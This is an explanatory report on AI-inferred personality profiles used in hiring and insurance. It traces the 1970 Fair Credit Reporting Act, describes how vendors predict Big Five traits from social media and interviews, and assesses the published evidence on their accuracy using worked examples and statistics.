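# Regulating AI-generated personality profiles used in hiring and insurance

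## Reports on character, and the 1970 law that governs them

An AI-generated personality profile is a set of traits that software predicts about a person from digital traces, such as posts, likes, browsing, location and driving data. Vendors offer these profiles to employers for hiring, and similar predictions can reach insurers deciding whom to cover and at what price. The US federal statute that comes closest to governing this business is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. Congress wrote it with human investigators and early computers in mind, and how much of today's business it covers is disputed.

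Ferretly, a company that screens job candidates' social media accounts, sells one such profile. Its Personality Insights feature uses a candidate's public posts to assess them on five scales, without having to ask the candidate anything: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ferretly's *Understanding Work Style Through Digital Footprints* presents the assessment as a way to learn how someone collaborates and handles pressure before hiring them. It also warns that a thin social media presence may make the results less reliable, that the insights are "not FCRA-certified", and that an employer may not base a decision against a candidate on them. Yet on its features page, where it lists the same five-trait assessments and prices reports from $29, Ferretly tells customers that every report meets FCRA standards.

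The two statements seem inconsistent. An employer who sees that a candidate scores low on conscientiousness and then hires someone else has rejected that candidate. It is hard to see why an employer would pay for a score that could never count against anyone.

### Character files before 1970

Companies sold judgments of character to employers and insurers long before software could analyze social media posts. On January 31, 1969, William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, introduced the bill that became the FCRA. His speech in the Congressional Record (1969) is still a good short account of the trade. He explained that credit bureaus mostly kept records of debts and payments, while other firms investigated how people lived. Retail Credit Co. of Atlanta, later renamed Equifax, had 1,800 offices in the United States and Canada and sold 35 million reports a year to 40,000 customers.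 It kept files on 45 million people, with notes on their drinking, marital quarrels, adultery, habits and morals.

When someone applied for a policy or a job, the insurer or employer ordered a report. An investigator compiled it cheaply in about 30 minutes, taking much of the material from neighbors. Pressed on this at a hearing, Retail Credit's general counsel answered, "What's wrong with hearsay? We all operate on hearsay everyday."

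Proxmire had letters from people harmed by such reports. A Pennsylvania woman failed to get major medical coverage because a report described her as an alcoholic, though by Proxmire's account she had taken no more than a dozen drinks in 20 years of marriage. An Ohio college student lost his car insurance because of a neighbor's secret testimony. A woman in Maine lost almost all her credit and her life, hospital and car insurance for "bad morals", because she had lived for 12 years as the common-law wife of a man whose wife would not divorce him. *U.S. moves to curb prying*, a 1971 newspaper article in the Papers Past archive, describes two women who needed insurance for a business deal. Retail Credit passed on neighbors' talk of "lesbian activities", though no neighbor claimed to have seen anything, and the insurer refused the policy.

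These are anecdotes, and most give only one side. Proxmire admitted that nobody had made a definitive study of how accurate the files were. Chalmers Wylie, an Ohio Republican who sat through six days of House hearings on the subject, conceded only that mistakes "occasionally occur" and that some people had found them difficult or impossible to correct. Proxmire also objected to reports on "character", "habits" and "morals" even if they were true. He said that the words were hard to define and that half an hour was too little time to judge anybody's morals, and he doubted that they were a lender's business.

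Secrecy made errors hard to correct. Until shortly before the speech, Retail Credit's standard contract forbade its customers to tell an applicant what a report contained or even who had written it. An insurer who read that an applicant drank could refuse the policy but could not explain why. The applicant had no way to find the firm that had supplied the report, which might then sell the same story to an employer. Retail Credit dropped the clause after hearings in the House. Most courts held that a firm reporting to a customer with a legitimate business interest was not liable for libel, even if the report was false, unless it had acted with malice. Only Oklahoma had a statute regulating the agencies, and it dated from 1910.

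Computers were arriving in the business at about the same time. The historian Josh Lauer, in *Database Panic*, traces the public alarm to 1966, when a congressional committee began investigating a proposed federal database. The plan failed, but the hearings revealed that private credit bureaus already had their own databases on the American public. By 1969, according to the Congressional Record, one California firm had 20 million credit files on computer tape and was adding 50,000 a week.

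Leonor Sullivan, the Missouri Democrat who presented the final bill to the House, made the best-known statement of this worry. In the Congressional Record (1970) for October 13, she warned that computerized data banks could turn a person's whole life into "impersonal 'blips'" in an unthinking machine, which could ruin the person's good reputation for no reason and leave them unable to get work or insurance. Two job applicants quoted the passage in their 2026 *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* against the hiring-software company Eightfold AI.

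The quotation does not quite fit modern software. Computers in 1970 stored entries without their context. Proxmire described a man who, after a severe injury, had missed several car payments with the lender's permission. The computer showed only that he had paid late, which was true but left out the reason. A program that reads someone's posts and reports low agreeableness makes a claim that was not in any file before. Sullivan's fear of a machine that could make a person unemployable still applies, but Congress chose remedies for bad records.

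### What the Act does

The FCRA became law on October 26, 1970 and took effect the following April. The Senate had attached it as a rider to a House bill on secret foreign bank accounts, after Sullivan's subcommittee twice failed to gather enough members to act on its own version.

The Act allows reports on character to be sold, subject to conditions. These apply to consumer reporting agencies, which are roughly businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information on people to supply reports to others, and to the employers, insurers and lenders who use their consumer reports. As Sullivan explained in the Congressional Record, an insurer or employer that rejects someone because of a report must tell that person so and give the agency's name and address. The Act's term for such a rejection is an "adverse action", which also covers lesser setbacks such as a higher premium. The person can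 then go to the agency and learn what the file contains. If the person disputes an entry, the agency must investigate again and correct the entry if it is wrong. If the dispute remains unresolved, the agency must record it, with a brief statement of the person's side.

An agency also has duties that apply before anyone complains. It must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, supply them only to users with a purpose that the Act permits, and drop most old adverse entries. Congress amended the Act in 1996 with particular attention to employment, and an employer now needs the applicant's written permission before ordering a report.

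Sullivan said that applicants should get all the information the agency would give its client, except medical information and the names of its sources. For example, if an agency planned to tell an insurer that an applicant uses marijuana, it could not satisfy the Act by telling the applicant that the file mentions "traits of moral laxity". Some senators read the wording more narrowly, and the dispute was still unresolved when the bill passed.

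She also listed the provisions she had lost. House negotiators wanted each agency to notify people once that it held an active file on them, but the Senate negotiators refused. As a result, people generally learned of a file under the 1970 Act only after it had hurt them, although the Act did require advance notice of reports based on interviews with neighbors and acquaintances. The Senate negotiators also rejected the privacy amendments. Sullivan thought the bill would protect people from inaccurate reports but would not adequately protect their privacy. Proxmire's point about morals therefore went largely unanswered, since apart from time limits on old entries, Congress let employers and insurers decide which facts about a person's character to buy.

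Federal agencies, state officials and individuals can all enforce the Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, had the main role from the beginning. House negotiators wanted it to have the power to write regulations under the Act, but Congress did not grant it. The FTC says it first brought a case against an employment background screening company in 2012. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010, also enforces the Act and writes most of the rules. State officials can sue on behalf of their residents. People can also sue over reports about themselves. They may recover their losses if a reporting agency was negligent, and punitive damages if it broke the law willfully, with attorney's fees in either case. For a rejected applicant with a small loss, the attorney's fees may matter most, since few lawyers would otherwise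 take the case.

The Act's name has long misled people about its scope. Its statement of purpose, which J. J. Keller reproduces on its compliance site, refers to "consumer credit, personnel, insurance, and other information", where "personnel" means hiring. In March 1970 the Federal Reserve (1970), commenting on the House version, described it as a bill about information bearing on people's "creditworthiness, insurability, or employability". Lawmakers were concerned with jobs and insurance as well as loans. Proxmire found that malicious gossip was most prevalent in the files of firms that investigated applicants for insurance and employment, and Sullivan told the House that a mistaken refusal of credit for a luxury troubled her much less than the loss of a good name. A vendor that handles no financial data may still fall squarely within the concerns they described.

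### Questionnaires and inferred traits

The five scales in Ferretly's product are the Big Five, the standard personality scales in psychology. Researchers who looked for these traits in LinkedIn profiles defined them for Hotel Online. Openness is a tendency to be curious and to appreciate divergent thinking. Conscientious people are organized, strive to achieve and follow rules. Extraverts are assertive and draw energy from company. Agreeableness covers altruism, modesty and cooperation, and neuroticism is a tendency toward negative emotions such as fear and sadness. Vendors often describe these traits in workplace terms. Ferretly describes neuroticism as "resilience and stress response", which sounds less like a comment on someone's mental state.

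Psychologists usually measure the Big Five with a questionnaire. People rate how well each statement describes them, and their answers add up to a score on each scale. They can flatter themselves, and job applicants have good reason to. But they know they are being tested, see the questions, and give the answers themselves.

An inferred trait is one that software predicts from other data, without the person having stated it. RecruitingDaily describes one tool that infers traits, Humantic AI, as giving recruiters a personality assessment of a candidate "without a test". A recruiter can use it without the candidate's participation or knowledge by entering the candidate's LinkedIn URL or email address. A dashboard then shows where the candidate falls on the Big Five personality traits and on DISC, a personality scheme popular in workplace training.

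In that respect, the inferred trait resembles the investigator's report of 1969 more than the questionnaire, because someone else makes the judgment without the person present. The inferred trait is harder to dispute, though. The woman in Pennsylvania could deny that she drank, and people who knew her could back her up, but someone whose profile shows low conscientiousness has no comparable event to deny, only a score that a program computed from signals that may not be disclosed.

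### Hiring, underwriting and the spread of AI screening

Buyers might use such a score in hiring and in insurance underwriting, both of which the FCRA has covered from the start. In hiring, an employer picks a few people out of many and seldom explains the decision to the rest. In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover a person, on what terms and at what price. A bad profile may keep an applicant from getting a job, while an insurance customer may never notice the harm, since it can be a somewhat higher premium.

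AI is common in hiring, though less widespread than vendors suggest. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. It found that 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in human resources, rising to 60% among organizations with at least 5,000 employees. SHRM did not weight the answers to match American employers as a whole, and it gives the sample size as both 1,908 and 1,722, so the percentages are approximate. Polls that word the question differently get much higher numbers. In *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, Bramwell reports a survey of 1,000 hiring managers for Resume Genius, a résumé-writing company, in which 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring. When asked what for, only 35% named screening or ranking applications.

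None of these figures measures the use of personality profiles. AI screening is a much wider category, and SHRM found that most of its uses were routine, such as extracting facts from résumés and scheduling interviews. A program that checks whether an applicant holds a nursing license, for example, screens applicants without inferring anything about their character. The potential market for profiles is still large. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates' Social Media*, says that roughly 70% of employers look at applicants' social media, and describes tools that automate the search and predict traits such as teamwork or leadership potential.

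The figures for insurance are even less precise. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their work, has surveyed insurers about AI. According to NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, 88% of 193 auto insurers use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it, as do 70% of home insurers, 58% of life insurers and 92% of health insurers. These percentages combine current use with intentions and cover marketing as well as underwriting, so they don't show how often insurers base prices on predictions about a person's character.

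A score for conscientiousness can reach an employer today much as a neighbor's remark did in 1969. Whether the FCRA governs it depends on whether the profile is a consumer report and its maker is a consumer reporting agency. Even if the Act applies, its duties may not fit. A right to correct the file helps a person whose file contains the wrong criminal record, but it may help much less when a person disagrees with a prediction. A vendor could also give every notice and answer every dispute on time while selling scores that are inaccurate or that shut out members of some groups more often than others.

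## How software infers traits from digital traces

Software that builds a personality profile works in roughly five steps. It collects digital traces and matches them to a person, converts them into numbers, predicts a trait from the numbers, turns the prediction into a percentile, label or paragraph, and delivers the result to whoever is making the hiring or insurance decision. Errors can enter at every step, and later steps tend to hide errors made earlier.

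Dana, an invented applicant, applies to a freight company for a job coordinating deliveries. Her LinkedIn page is short and out of date. It shows three jobs that each lasted less than a year and a nine-month gap, when she was ill. It doesn't list the job she has held for the past three years. On a public social media account, she jokes about group projects, often posts after midnight because she works night shifts, and has reposted messages supporting a strike at a former employer. The freight company buys a profile that describes her as "low conscientiousness, not a team player".

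### Finding the right person

A recruiter can start a search with one or two identifying details. Crystal, a company that predicts personality from public data, offers to find someone from an email address, a LinkedIn URL, or a name and employer, according to its *The personality API for agents that talk to people*. Humantic AI also accepts a Twitter handle. Ferretly lets customers upload a résumé, an ID or a photo. It then compares names, usernames, images and locations with a database of a billion profiles.

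Names are poor identifiers. Fama, a company that screens social media for employers, found that when it matched profiles on only two identifiers, more than 32% belonged to someone else. With three identifiers, the figure fell below 1%. In Fama's example, searching LinkedIn for Bob Johnson in Scottsdale, Arizona, matches more than 40 people. Fama gives no details of the test, and it has an interest in defending its requirement for three identifiers, which annoys some customers because it sometimes leaves out a candidate's real account.

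Wrongly matching an applicant with a stranger's posts does more lasting damage in a personality profile than in a report that shows the posts themselves. The applicant could disown a screenshot of a stranger's post, but a score for conscientiousness blends the stranger's posts with the applicant's own, and nobody reading the score can tell. In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal and found that Humantic AI persistently linked pieces of data, often incorrectly.

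Even when the software finds the right account, the information in it may be out of date. Under Humantic AI's *Terms of Service* (2023), the company has no obligation to "validate, update or refresh" its data and does not promise that the data are current, accurate or complete. As a result, the software counts Dana's three short jobs but not the three-year one.

### Turning traces into numbers

Statistical models take numerical inputs, which developers call features. The simplest are word counts. Humantic AI traces part of its method to Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in preset categories, such as pronouns. The company combines these counts with activity patterns, profile details and metadata. For example, its models associate agreeableness with the number of recommendations someone has written for others on LinkedIn, although the company says this number has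 a tiny effect by itself.

Newer systems convert whole passages into vectors, long lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) illustrates this with the word "green". A green car and green grass get similar vectors, while a company's green initiative gets a different one. Vectors capture more than word counts do, but they make it harder to tell which of a person's words affected the result.

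Many people have written too little in public for either approach to work. Humantic AI says it needs more than 2,000 words for high accuracy from language alone. It makes no prediction from fewer than 300, and it attaches a confidence score to each result. It also acknowledges that some LinkedIn profiles are written by other people, so it gives more weight to comments and recommendations. According to an older page from Crystal, its software predicts from attributes such as job title, employer and location when the text sample is too small. The resulting profile describes people in similar jobs more than it describes the candidate.

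This step also loses context. Dana works night shifts, so the software records a high share of posts after midnight. That figure is correct, but the reason for it is missing, as it was for the late payments in Proxmire's story.

### Training a model on questionnaires

In the older method, developers collect digital traces from people who have also taken a personality questionnaire, then fit a model that predicts the questionnaire results from the traces. Park, Schwartz and colleagues did this in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (2014), using the writing of 66,732 Facebook users and their answers to a Big Five questionnaire.

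The simplest version is a linear model. For person $i$, it predicts a trait score $\hat{y}_i$ by multiplying each feature $x$ by a weight $b$ and adding up the results:

$$\hat{y}_i = b_0 + b_1x_{i1} + b_2x_{i2} + \dots + b_kx_{ik}$$

Training means choosing the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the questionnaire scores $y_i$. The usual measure of error is the sum of squared differences over all $n$ people in the training data:

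$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$$

With thousands of features, a model can fit chance patterns in the training data. Developers therefore usually penalize large weights and test the model on people whose data they left out of training.

Suppose that a vendor predicts conscientiousness on a scale from 1 to 5 from only three features: the share of posts after midnight, the use of words about planning, and the average length of the person's jobs. Each feature counts how many standard deviations, or typical distances from the average, the person is above or below other people. The fitted model is:

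$$\text{score} = 3.6 - 0.2(\text{late posts}) + 0.2(\text{planning words}) + 0.1(\text{job length})$$

Dana is one standard deviation above average on late posts, half a standard deviation below on planning words, and one below on job length. Her predicted score is 3.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 3.2. These weights are invented, but a linear model with thousands of features does the same arithmetic.

The model estimates how Dana would have described herself on a questionnaire, based on the answers of people with similar traces. It has no data on whether she meets deadlines. If the training data included few night workers, the weight on late-night posts mostly reflects people who stayed up for other reasons.

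Crystal's *Personality API methodology* lists scores for dozens of job titles, skills and industries on the four DISC traits, which are dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Nurses get 8.33 for steadiness, for example, and waitresses get 8.54 for influence. The scores look like weights in a linear model, though Crystal does not explain their units or how it combines them. Some scores look unreliable. "Publicist" and "import/export" both have exactly 28.97 for conscientiousness, far above almost everything else listed. This could happen if very few people in the data had either entry, but Crystal does not publish the counts.

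### Asking a language model

The newer method skips the training on questionnaires. Someone gives a person's text to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and asks it to rate the person on each trait. The model's ratings draw on associations between language and character in the text it learned from. Researchers call this zero-shot inference because the developers never trained the model for this task. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) tested this method with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded.

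Suppose the vendor uses this method to rate Dana's agreeableness from 1 to 5. It submits her posts and gets a 2, with an explanation that cites her jokes about group projects and her hostility to management. Another reader could take her posts about the strike as a sign that she stands by her coworkers, which is close to what "team player" means.

This procedure does not tie a rating of 2 to any questionnaire score. The vendor could check the ratings against the scores of people who have taken a test, but the method produces ratings without that check. Rewording the request or updating the model may change the rating. The model's explanation is also a weak safeguard, because it is more generated text and may not reflect what produced the rating.

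A recruiter can cheaply infer a candidate's personality with a chatbot, without buying a profile. Crystal sells an alternative, but it fairly criticizes chatbots for returning a confident DISC type from a LinkedIn profile "with nothing to check it against".

Many products combine elements of both methods, so a vendor's statement that it "uses a language model" reveals little about how it validated its scores. HireVue, for example, uses a language model to turn answers into vectors, then trains a separate model to score them.

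### From a score to a label

Predictions from weak evidence bunch together near the average, so a prediction slightly below average can rank very low. Dana's predicted 3.2 is only 0.4 points below the average of 3.6, a gap that a recruiter would probably consider small. But if the predictions for all applicants follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, Dana is at the 9th percentile, and a vendor that labels the bottom fifth "low" will label her low.

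People's questionnaire scores vary more than the model's predictions. Suppose the questionnaire scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. Even if the model is right on average, about a quarter of the people with a predicted score of 3.2 would score above average if they took the questionnaire. The label "low" doesn't convey this uncertainty. In this example, the correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores is about 0.43, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

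Correcting the data may not help Dana. If the vendor adds her current job and her average job length becomes typical, her score rises to 3.3 and her rank to the 16th percentile, which is still "low". Ignoring the late posts as well would lift her to the 37th percentile and out of the "low" category. But she did write those posts after midnight, so they are not an error she can correct.

Products differ in what their numbers mean. According to Ferretly's *Step 1*, results show a percentage for each trait, and 75% openness means a relatively high estimated level. A customer could easily mistake this for a percentile or for a 75% chance that the candidate is open-minded. HireVue describes its score as a percentile among everyone who applied for the same position, so the same answers can earn a lower score in a stronger pool.

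Employers then use cutoffs to decide how to treat candidates of different ranks. In an example from HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (copyright 2022), candidates from 0 to 33% are placed in a low tier, and a recruiter watches their interviews only if there are too few other candidates. A small difference in rank can therefore determine whether anyone watches a candidate's interview. In its current customer guide, HireVue stresses that employers set these cutoffs and make the final decision.

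When a profile is a written paragraph, a language model may have produced it, and fluent prose can hide how close the underlying scores were. Crystal's *Pasting your DISC scores into ChatGPT?* (2026) compared the company's own system with four general-purpose models, giving each the test scores of 100 people. When two personality types were nearly tied, Crystal's system wrote that the person was "leaning" toward one 93% of the time, while each of the other models did so less than 5% of the time. Crystal designed the comparison around rules built into its own product, so its better result is unsurprising. The other models' failure to report near-ties is still worrying, especially because these scores came from assessments that people had taken, and scores predicted from a LinkedIn page are less certain.

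The decision-maker usually sees only the finished profile. Crystal says in its *Privacy Policy* that it discloses its "assumptions and determinations" to customers but not the specific data behind them. An employer that received Dana's profile on those terms could not discover that the time of day she posted had counted against her.

### What vendors sell in 2026

Crystal and Humantic AI profile people from public pages, but neither sells only to employers. Crystal now markets its predictions to developers of AI agents, which can look up a person mid-task, and it lists outreach to job candidates among the uses. In its main hiring product, described in *Prepare for every candidate conversation*, the employer invites candidates to complete an assessment, and the software suggests interview questions based on the results. But Crystal's *Elevate talent acquisition with personality data* also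 offers human resources staff a candidate's "personality fit on the fly". Humantic AI's account of its method is written mainly for salespeople, while its page for developers mentions hiring teams. Its terms describe the insights as "only suggestive in nature" and leave the risk of relying on them with the customer.

Social media screeners mostly look for misconduct. According to Fama's *How Does a Social Media Background Check Work?*, software sorts public posts into categories such as threats, harassment and fraud, analysts review every flagged item, and the employer gets screenshots on a timeline. Fama (2026) reported that 6.45% of its screenings in 2025 turned up such a risk. Fama also says that employers look for "cultural alignment". Ferretly sells trait scores alongside its misconduct reports and can keep monitoring people after they are hired. The CFPB includes both companies in its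 list of consumer reporting companies (CFPB, *Ferretly*; CFPB, *Fama Technologies*).

Interview-scoring software uses material that candidates knowingly provide. HireVue transcribes a recorded answer, converts the text into vectors and predicts how trained human raters would score the answer on a competency such as adaptability. It has 19 such models, tuned on more than 1.5 million transcripts, and says that they do not use faces, surroundings or tone of voice. Because the models predict human ratings of an answer, they are not quite personality tests. HireVue sells a personality test separately, as a game in which candidates respond to images and adjectives and get Big Five scores. Candidates can decline AI scoring and have a recruiter review their interviews instead.

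Retorio, a German company, once advertised that it could detect Big Five traits from short application videos. It has since described itself as an AI coaching platform. Chatbots can also infer traits from a conversation, but Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) found in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* that such inferences predicted outcomes less well than conventional tests did. Broader hiring tools may infer traits as well. According to the National Law Review, the lawsuit against Eightfold AI alleges that the company's scores for candidates' likelihood of success create inferences about personality.

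The Future of Privacy Forum's *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2026) observes that, in addition to scoring tools, employers now use generative and agentic tools, which draft messages and summarize information about candidates. A label such as Dana's could pass from one program into another's summary without its confidence score before any person reads it.

Insurers can use behavioral scores that don't mention personality traits. A driving score, for example, may be based on speed, hard braking and the time of day, and its developers typically train it to predict insurance claims. Such a score might raise a night-shift worker's premium because of when she drives home, even if no one has described her as careless.

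## How accurate the inferences are

The freight company's profile rates Dana's conscientiousness as low. That rating might not match her own answers on a questionnaire. It might change if the vendor scored her résumé instead of her LinkedIn page. Or it might be accurate but useless, because people with that score get deliveries out on time as often as anyone else.

In psychology, a measure's reliability is how consistently it gives the same result for the same person when nothing relevant has changed. Its validity is how well it measures what it claims to measure, or predicts what the buyer wants to predict. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms for everybody is perfectly reliable but has no validity. Researchers have mostly tested whether inferred scores match questionnaire results, which is the easiest thing to check. Employers and insurers have more reason to care about prediction,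 for which there is the least evidence.

### Facebook Likes and the early results

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel drew wide attention to the subject in 2013 by using regression models to predict the traits of more than 58,000 volunteers from their Facebook Likes. The models predicted openness nearly as accurately as people's scores on a personality test predict their scores when they retake it. They also distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases.

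Two years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a computer's personality judgments with those of people's friends. Their abstract, which MindBlog (2015) reproduces, describes 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item questionnaire. The computer's predictions from Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with the questionnaire results, compared with 0.49 for ratings by Facebook friends. Only a spouse came close to the computer's accuracy, according to Stanford News (2015).

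These are good results, but they have limited bearing on hiring. The volunteers had no job at stake, and a recruiter cannot usually see what a candidate has liked on Facebook. The products on sale mostly analyze LinkedIn pages and public posts.

Reviews that pooled many studies found lower figures. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Conscientiousness came out at 0.35, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*. Accuracy improved when the models also had demographic data, so some of their success may have come from guessing what people of a given age or sex are like. *Digital data and personality* (2024), a later review, put the average correlation across 42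 studies at 0.30. It also pooled 30 samples in which people judged other people, and those judgments correlated with self-reports at 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the trait. This casts doubt on the idea that software generally judges personality better than friends do, but it doesn't overturn the 2015 result, because the humans and the computers were not judging the same people from the same information.

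### What a correlation means for one applicant

It is hard to picture how good or bad a correlation of 0.3 is. Suppose that a trait $T$ and an inferred score $S$ both follow bell curves, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. The score is then a mixture of the trait and some unrelated noise $E$:

$$S = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

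Plot each person as a point, with $T$ on one axis and $E$ on the other. The points form a round cloud, so the share of people inside any wedge drawn from the center depends only on the angle of the wedge. People who are above average on both the trait and the score fill a wedge of $\pi/2 + \arcsin r$, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. Half of all people have an above-average score. The chance that someone scored in the upper half truly belongs there is therefore:

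$$P(T>0 \mid S>0) = \frac{(\pi/2 + \arcsin r)/2\pi}{1/2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.3 gives about 60% and a correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The same assumptions also give the error rates for a vendor that, like Dana's, labels the bottom fifth of scores "low".

| Correlation | Scored in upper half and truly there | Scored in bottom fifth and truly there | Scored in bottom fifth but truly above average |
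|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 28% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 44% | 22% |

At a correlation of 0.3, people labeled "low" are as likely to be above average as to be in the bottom fifth. The correlation in Dana's invented example was 0.43, which is higher than most published results for social media.

A weakly accurate score can still help a company that hires thousands of people, provided that the trait matters for the job. Small gains add up over many hires, even if the company never finds out which rejections were mistakes. Those gains don't help a rejected applicant, who was judged by a score with only 60% accuracy.

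### Language models

Language models have made these predictions much cheaper, but published tests on public posts do not show that the predictions have become more accurate. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz got an average correlation of 0.29 from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about the same as with older methods.

A more recent test found lower accuracy. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italian users, most of them under 26. Each model rated every person ten times for each year of posts, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Even when they combined both models and both years, the correlations with users' self-ratings ranged only from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion.

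Their abstract gives higher numbers, from 0.18 to 0.31, because they corrected for error in the questionnaire, which had only two items per trait. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. For extraversion, with a reliability of 0.70, that is:

$$\frac{0.23}{\sqrt{0.70}} \approx 0.27$$

Adjusting for the questionnaire's reliability is reasonable, since an unreliable questionnaire makes any prediction of its scores look less accurate. The adjustment is less dependable for agreeableness, where the reliability was only 0.32.

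The models did especially poorly on conscientiousness, probably the trait employers want most. On a seven-point scale, their combined ratings differed from people's self-ratings by 2.01 points on average, compared with 2.05 for random guesses. This was partly because both models rated nearly everyone too low. That bias matters less to an employer who only ranks candidates against each other, but the models' ratings were also only weakly correlated with self-ratings, at 0.17.

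The two models' ratings agreed much more closely with each other than with the self-reports of the people being rated. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.83 between the models and 0.23 with the self-reports. A recruiter who checks one chatbot's assessment of a candidate against another's will therefore usually find that they match, but this is weak evidence that either is accurate.

Interviews contain more material than posts, but that has not always made the inferences more accurate. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) asked three models to rate the speakers in 555 interviews, in which American adults talked about recent experiences. The highest correlation for any of the five traits was 0.25, for conscientiousness. When they ran GPT-4o Mini three times on the same interviews, its conscientiousness ratings had a reliability of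 1.00, the maximum, even though they were only weakly accurate. With only 100 tokens of text, roughly 75 words, most correlations fell below 0.06, which suggests that a short LinkedIn summary is a poor basis for profiling a candidate.

In October 2026 the same group reported a much better result from 518 of those interviews (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*). When they asked GPT-5 mini directly, the highest correlation was 0.16. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, training it further on four-fifths of the interviews together with the speakers' questionnaire scores. On the remaining fifth, the correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but it was slightly negative for openness.

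If the correlation of 0.72 is real, it would put about 76% of people on the correct side of the median. But the interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year college students, and many of the questions differed between groups. A model could learn to recognize a firefighter's interview and predict the average firefighter's score without detecting anything about the individual. Training on four groups and testing on the fifth would show whether this happened. A simpler model in the same study predicted conscientiousness best after training on only 82 interviews and got worse with more, which would be surprising if it were learning subtle signs of character. The researchers suggest that untuned settings may partly explain this, and they warn that their results may not hold equally in any single population.

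Other researchers have also found that training helps, which makes that finding more credible. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared several ways of scoring people's written answers. Fine-tuned models matched self-reports best and untrained ones worst, although every method had some validity. Questions aimed at a particular trait also worked better than general ones. When the researchers trained models to predict how human readers would rate the answers, the correlation averaged 0.83. Predicting human ratings, as interview-scoring products such as HireVue's do, is evidently much easier than finding out what a person is like.

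The strongest result for models not trained for the task comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). Seven commercial models scored people's personalities from either their spontaneous streams of thought or their daily video diaries. The models' average scores agreed with self-reports about as well as ratings by people who know the person usually do, or better. The scores also predicted daily behavior and mental health outcomes. The University of Michigan's article on the study, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, claimed that AI may understand people better than close family and friends do. The article later acknowledges that the study of just over 160 people did not directly compare the AI with friends or family.

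Zhu and his coauthors think the difference in material may partly explain why Wright's group did so much better than they did. People in Wright's study told researchers whatever was on their minds and had nothing at stake. Employers don't have recordings like that, and a candidate who knew an employer was listening would not speak as freely.

An employer can ask questions, though. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each participant, asking, for example, how they had handled a recent mistake. The model's personality scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58. With only 33 participants, the true correlations could be much higher or lower. Matšenas and colleagues also cite Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke, who reached an average correlation of 0.37 with a model built on job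 interview transcripts.

For a language model reading public posts without training for this task, 0.2 to 0.3 seems a fair estimate at the end of 2026. Models trained on large sets of posts and questionnaires have done a little better. The numbers rise when people answer questions designed to bring out a trait. All the models in these tests are older or smaller than the best ones now on sale. Stronger models may find more in the same text, but they still can't find information it doesn't contain, such as the fact that Dana works nights, which her posts don't mention.

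### What "80% accurate" can mean

Vendors tend to quote percentages instead of correlations. When Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited two products for *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Humantic AI was claiming 80 to 100% accuracy and Crystal 80%. Neither company explained how it defined accuracy.

If 80% meant placing people in the correct half of a trait, the correlation would have to be about 0.81 by the formula above. No study described here found a correlation close to that using public posts or résumés. The vendors may have meant something looser, such as coming close to a person's score. In the 2025 interview study, more than 70% of a model's ratings usually fell within one step of the person's own on a five-point scale. For openness, GPT-4.1 Mini's ratings were that close for 90% of people, although no model's correlation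 for that trait exceeded 0.15. Most people score near the middle, so a program that rates everyone as average will be roughly right about most of them but won't show an employer how they differ.

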